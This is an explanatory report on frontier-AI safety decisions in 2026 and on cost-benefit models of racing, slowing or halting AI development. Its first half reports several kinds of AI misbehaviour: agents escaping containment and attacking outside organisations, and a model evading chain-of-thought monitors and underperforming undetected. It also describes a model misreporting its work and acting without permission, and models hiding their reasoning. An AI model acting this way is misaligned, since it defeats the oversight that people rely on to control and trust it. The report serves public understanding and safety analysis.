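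On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Over the summer, AI agents had also escaped containment during tests and attacked outside organisations.

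| Decision | Reason given | Evidence cited | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | Safeguards had to stay ahead of the models' abilities | The escape in July and early tests of Astra | OpenAI, in an unsigned post |
| Release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with limited access to advanced cyber features | Safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough | Tests of refusals, behaviour and monitoring | OpenAI, in unsigned posts |
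| Pause training of its most capable models in late September | A gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions | An agent had used the gap to query a public chatbot | OpenAI |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra and worse at staying within its permissions | Internal tests | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, and Sam Altman, chief executive |

The posts about the August pause and the September release use "we" throughout and do not name the people who made the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such judgments and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The public knows much more about the *Challenger* launch decision, including which manager changed his recommendation.

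The August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its research systems better and expand its monitoring. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious type is a false alarm, they must now stop the activity. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

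OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. Within a month, an agent found a gap that those requirements had left in its internet restrictions. OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. In November it reported that it now believed frontier training should have no live internet access. Cutting off access entirely is easier to assess than restricting what a connected model may do.

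These pauses also weaken the argument that no company can slow down alone, which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made, according to Semafor. OpenAI slowed down alone twice, and said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". But a company that can withstand a delay of a few weeks may not be able to withstand one of a year.

### The case for releasing a Critical model

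OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents strong evidence that the Astra model was dangerous. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a newer set of flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had known about. With expert testers, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

The evidence for Astra's safeguards came mostly from comparisons with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for hacking help, while Sol refused 59%. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about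 half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Refusing 91.5% of such requests is a clear improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore added other layers, including filters and stricter treatment of high-risk accounts, and initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The clean result on attacks, like any run of successful tests, does not rule out a small rate of misbehaviour, especially in situations unlike the test.

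OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in one of the safeguards, the monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before acting). Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

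OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that other tests showed Astra breaking fewer rules than Sol. This is relevant but does not fully answer the problem, because monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour that the other tests missed. Good results on those tests therefore cannot make up for weaker monitoring. The tests are also less convincing if a model can hide what it is able to do.

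The government also reviewed Astra. Altman said OpenAI had submitted it under a voluntary federal programme, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards are confidential and nobody has to publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much the review strengthens the case for release.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

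### Why OpenAI withheld the next model

Less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Jain. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to keep the underlying model and train it further. Altman described the decision on CNBC as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

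If he was right, this was not a hard test of whether OpenAI would give up a profitable model for safety, since customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work. It does show that researchers' concerns could stop a release.

OpenAI had used the same kind of comparison to justify releasing Astra, which behaved better than Sol, and withholding GPT-6.1, which behaved worse than Astra. Like Gryphon's comparison of viruses, this comparison does not show whether the baseline was safe enough. It can also mislead when models become more capable, because a model that misbehaves half as often but can do ten times as much damage each time causes five times the expected harm.

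### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case therefore has to defend an absolute claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

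Suppose a company wants to train a coding model for a month on computers that have no internet connection. A very short safety case might contain:

- a claim that the model will not reach the internet during training;
- an argument that there is no outside connection, and that a monitor will stop the training if the model tries to create one;
- evidence that a team of attackers spent two weeks trying to get out and failed, and that the monitor caught 98 of 100 staged attempts;
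- stated doubts, because the attackers used an older and weaker model, and the staged attempts may have been cruder than real ones.

A critic can challenge any of these points much more easily than a verdict of "low risk". The first doubt is serious here because the model will become more capable during the month. The company could respond with staged approval, in which it pauses after two weeks, lets the half-trained model attack the containment, and decides again whether to continue.

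On 28 September, the day of the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of AI, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

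According to the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require someone outside the team that wrote the case to write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

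These rules address several failures at NASA in 1986, when a written objection never reached the officials with authority over the launch. But the people with vetoes all work for the company, and thezvi would prefer to give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff as well. He also doubts that a list of known risks, however long, can make a sufficiently advanced AI safe, and he wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when safeguards stop it.

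A good document is also of little use if the people making the decision do not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that time pressure and AI-written documents make this lack of understanding more likely, because a text can look coherent even if no one has understood the system. It argues that decision-makers should demonstrate that they understand the system, the argument for its safety, the decision and how they have framed it. For each, they should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and should list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

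In the training example, a reviewer might ask the executive in charge what would happen if the monitor failed in the third week. An executive who could not answer would have no basis for approving the run, even if the safety case was sound. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They designed tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unclear whether a good score would reflect real understanding or only good preparation.

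### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up with AI's abilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks nobody had assigned them. He thought more capable agents that behaved this way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

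Amodei did not want training to stop. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

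Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models, so they could find a problem before a model was released. The role Amodei described does not include stopping a training run, so its effect depends on who acts on the findings and on what the evaluators may publish. Limits on publication were already a problem with METR's report on Anthropic, which was redacted.

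On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, but it could make a company that ignores its auditor easier to embarrass if the auditor's findings become public.

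In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the view that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. This is a good reason to attach conditions to any risk estimate. But no single company controls all of those choices, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A company that proceeds still accepts whatever risk remains after accounting for its own precautions and its competitors' likely behaviour.

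### Criticism from both sides

Some critics think the companies are not nearly careful enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind, which does not make Amodei's argument wrong but is a good reason for someone else to set the pace.

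Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed actions by Anthropic that seemed inconsistent with its warnings, including the rewritten policy, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with his own list, including the delayed release of a model called Mythos and strict filters against biological misuse. thezvi accepts that these steps cost Anthropic a great deal. They show that the company sometimes gives up money for safety, but not that it would give up its lead.

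David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's system card, resigned from OpenAI in the autumn. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, published by thezvi, quotes him as writing that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. His opinion carries weight because he had written the company's public account of its own safety.

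Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approved its safeguards. His lawyers argued that AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by saying they cannot slow down unless someone forces them to.

Other critics reject the case for slowing down. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears "made up". Chinese officials called them "fearmongering", and a state newspaper described the proposals as a way to contain China. Neither Nvidia nor China is neutral, since Nvidia profits from AI development and China wants to catch up. But the Chinese suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China behind and supports restrictions on its access to advanced chips.

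### Decisions since October

By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own employees, and another before public release. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic still doubted whether some unreleased models would ever be safe to release. According to unnamed sources, some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If so, other models were beginning to show the weakness OpenAI had found in Astra when it told that model to evade monitoring.

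OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass a safety check before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Such a rule would make it easier for a company to wait, because its competitors would have to pass the same check. But OpenAI has not specified where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to cross it.

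## Cost-benefit arguments for racing, slowing or stopping AI development

Anthropic and OpenAI explained their 2026 decisions without calculating whether the benefits of faster AI outweighed the risk of catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate this, and their answers range from launching superintelligence at once to banning it for decades. They disagree mainly about whose lives to count, how much a longer or richer life is worth, and what rivals would do during a pause.

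### A year's delay against everyone's death

The strongest case for speed is that superintelligence might save people who would otherwise die soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, each year without it would mean that many preventable deaths. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the surgery also dies.

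Suppose a system would prevent 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Waiting a year costs 60 million lives. If the wait also lowers the chance that the system kills everyone by d, it saves 8 billion × d lives on average. The two are equal when

d = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.0075.

Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the total risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, no delay can reduce it by that much. If the risk is 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than about a thirteenth of the risk.

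The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| The system prevents 60 million deaths a year | 0.75 points |
| An immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.38 points |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 points |
| A safe system has only a 10% chance of preventing the deaths | 0.075 points |
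| 10¹⁶ future people also count | 0.0000006 points |

The figure in the second row is lower because people who die during the wait would have lived only if an immediate launch had been safe. The third row applies to a system that cures today's diseases but does not stop ageing. If it also stopped ageing, someone who died during the wait would lose the same long future as someone who died in a catastrophe, and the break-even point would return to 0.75.

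The last row uses an estimate of Earth's potential future population that *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) takes from Bostrom's earlier work. With this estimate, almost any improvement in safety justifies a delay, unless waiting exposes humanity to other extinction risks. If a year without superintelligence carried a 0.1% chance of extinction from war or engineered disease, and superintelligence would have removed that risk, a one-year delay would have to cut the extinction risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be justified. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

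### Jones on growth and extinction

Faster economic growth is the other large benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction it could justify. He assumes that AI raises annual consumption growth from 2% to 10% but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year it runs. He describes his values for that chance, 1% and 2%, as "completely made up".

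In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth, so society should run the AI. At a 2% chance, the loss rises to 12% and exceeds the gain, so society should shut the AI down immediately.

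Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should eventually stop running the AI, because people value their lives more as they get richer. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit however rich people become, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

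In a second version of the model, all the risk comes at launch, and AI may also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which launching would still be worthwhile.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, while doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of more than one in four. Anyone defending a large risk therefore has to rely more on medical advances than on economic growth.

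In Jones's model, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. Jones adds up well-being over everyone alive, and longer lives mean a larger population, so the benefit grows as the future is discounted less. This result should not persuade anyone who doubts that adding people makes up for a chance of killing everyone who exists.

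Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. He leaves out safety research, and concedes that it may be best to wait while such research is still lowering the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include gains in safety from pausing. After he corrected a coding error in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases in his model.

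### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom considers only people now alive and starts with a choice between launching now and never. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

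(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A choice between now and never leaves out waiting, so Bostrom then looks for the best launch date, assuming safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 20% risk at the start | 50% | 95% |
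|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The recommended waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. Waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves fast. Small changes to the assumptions can reverse a result. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, valuing each future year of life 3% less than the year before changes the answer from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the answer is again to launch at once.

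The result depends just as much on the death rate. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. But 62 million deaths a year among 8 billion people is less than 0.8%, because most people now alive are decades from death. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The 11-year estimate is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the case for hurrying is still much weaker with the actual death rate.

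Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly, so a pause of months or a few years at that point achieves more than an earlier one. This advice depends on containment holding during those tests and on the developer being free to wait.

Bostrom also acknowledges that the best launch date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader called the work a correct calculation that assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he was examining one element of a larger moral view and would not endorse it as the whole.

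### Whether a rival would build it anyway

A pause achieves little if someone else builds the same system, as the Manhattan Project's leaders feared Germany would. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the modern version of this argument for racing, then argues against it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who controls it, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

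If two states both hold back, each scores 3 in their illustration. If both race, each scores 2, and if only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. Racing gives each state a higher score whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma. But if racing is so dangerous that doing it alone scores less than 3, each state does best to hold back as long as the other does, though racing still scores higher against a rival that is certain to race.

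Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe has to be before two states prefer to pause. They assume that racing makes a state faster but gives it a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs each state C. For equally matched states, a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

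- if C is below about 1.6, both states race;
- if C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it does not;
- if C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A government that thought losing control of AI was ten times as bad as winning the race was good would therefore pause even if it did not trust its rival. The thresholds fall if winning matters less or uncertainty is greater. A state that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to catch up.

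The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be, because a state that pauses can still win. With the numbers above, a pausing state beats a racing one about 18% of the time, and two states that pause have equal chances of a safe win. In a real moratorium, nobody would get the prize. The model also has only two states, which each choose once and know how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a pause currently look limited, but argue that rising concern among experts and governments is bringing them closer. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

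Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion with a model from December 2025. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, S the share of its value that goes to whoever comes second, I the cost of launching it, and D the loss to each side from a catastrophe. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

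Both lines contain the same loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If V is 10, π is 80%, S is 0, I is 1 and D is 100, leading is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and following is worth −20. Each state prefers to lead, although both would be better off at 0 if nobody launched. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it covers any V between 1.25 and 26.25, and a larger D would widen it.

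The follower's payoff of −20 rests on the assumption that the rival will launch and that its system will be just as dangerous. If one state's restraint led the other to hold back too, waiting would be worth 0 and neither would launch. Tan's model covers a race already under way, and he acknowledges that an earlier model, which started before the race, allowed stable cooperation. In the model Roussel and colleagues use, by contrast, a state that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe because it might still win safely. Which model fits better depends on whether governments can still influence each other's plans.

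In Tan's race, a state has more reason to lead if it fears that its rival is careless. If it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, following is worth −30, and the advantage of leading grows from 7 to 17. The most worried developer may therefore race hardest. Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

Tan's two remedies are to share the prize and to make developers liable for the damage they cause. If the follower received 45% of the prize, leading would be worth −16.6 and following −16.4, so neither side would want to launch first. Tan argues that liability could deter unsafe launches even though nobody could collect after an extinction, because the faults that could cause extinction also cause smaller disasters.

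### Limiting both danger and delay

A regulator might try to slow development without letting a rival catch up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk from each company at about 1% a month, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to overtake a leader that stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can guarantee both a risk ceiling and a deadline.

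A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of catastrophe in that year is

1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11%.

The proposed cap applies to each company separately. If five companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, their combined risk over a year would be about 45%.

In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times, which takes about 17 months if all the company's computing power goes to safety and the research is as productive as expected. If the research is less than 57% as productive as expected, no policy can meet both the 30-month deadline and the ceiling.

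Doing safety research first and then following the original development schedule can work. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year's delay the company needs only an eighth of its computers for capability research instead of half, and the rest can keep working on safety. At the lowest research productivity that lets the company keep both promises under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

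A fall of 67 points is about 90 times the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay. But the 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment rather than a measurement. Gan also assumes that lessons from weaker systems will protect stronger ones and that outside assessors can tell how close a company is to the ceiling. He models the rival only as a fixed deadline, so the rival never reacts.

### An international halt

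Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not worth the risk, even for the state likely to win. Racing leaves less time for safety work and gives other states a reason to attack before they lose. The winner also might not gain the complete dominance that advocates of racing expect. And a state's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race, so a government that says it has no choice but to race may have helped create the pressure to do so.

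In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

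Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². Training the model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing systems, but groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored buildings. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. It would enforce these rules with inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

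Chips are the easiest part of AI development to police, because training the most capable models takes thousands of chips that few companies can make. Research is much harder to police. Scher and colleagues admit that better methods will let a given amount of computing produce more capable systems, so the coalition would have to detect forbidden research through interviews and whistleblowers. They also accept that the treaty could leak secrets, create openings for authoritarian control and give up America's lead, and that no government currently has the political will to sign it.

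Bostrom lists further ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to secret military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. These are reasons to design a halt carefully, but some also apply to racing, which can push work into secret military programmes too.

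The length of the halt is another difficulty, since Scher and colleagues say it could last decades. They call even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. If a safe system would prevent 60 million deaths a year, a 20-year halt would leave about 1.2 billion deaths unprevented, equal to 15% of the people now alive. Removing a 10% risk of extinction would save an expected 800 million lives, enough to justify a halt of only about 13 years. To justify a longer one, a person would have to estimate a higher risk, doubt the medical benefits, or give some weight to future generations. Scher and colleagues can argue that the risk is higher, because they believe developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe.

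### Risk without consent

These calculations weigh one person's gain against another's loss without either person's consent. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sensible passenger would refuse, and can do so because the driver asked. Häggström points out that AI companies have asked hardly any of the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

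A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this deserves serious weight, but he notes that theorists still dispute such calculations, and he does not base his case on them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, and calls such a personal limit a "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying a limit like that to each new model, because at 2% per release the total chance of extinction passes 50% after 35 releases.

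Doctors need their patients' consent. If everyone on Earth had the same right to refuse a technology, one person could stop any project that affected the whole world, but without that right, some people would face the danger against their will. Häggström concludes that medical consent does not fit such projects, but that AI companies still need democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

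Bostrom's surgery comparison is weakest on the question of who bears the risk. A heart patient risks their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of healthy people who would rather wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the push for faster AI in recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should favour an earlier launch than younger people do, but Bostrom allows that people who disagree about the danger will want different dates.

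Supporters of speed can answer that dying people have not consented to a halt either. This is a serious reply if failing to save someone is as bad as killing them, as expected-value calculations assume. Many people think killing is worse. On their view, a developer needs permission to expose everyone to a new danger, but not to decline to build the system. Banning others from building it is harder to defend than declining to build it, because a ban stops a possible rescue. A government that imposes one should have to justify it to the people who might have been saved.

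Voters in one country also cannot consent on behalf of the rest of the world, just as Americans could not consent to the Castle Bravo nuclear test on behalf of the Marshall Islanders. There is little evidence of what people want. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute wants a ban and the poll covers only one country, but the result gives companies no reason to assume that the public would accept the risk.
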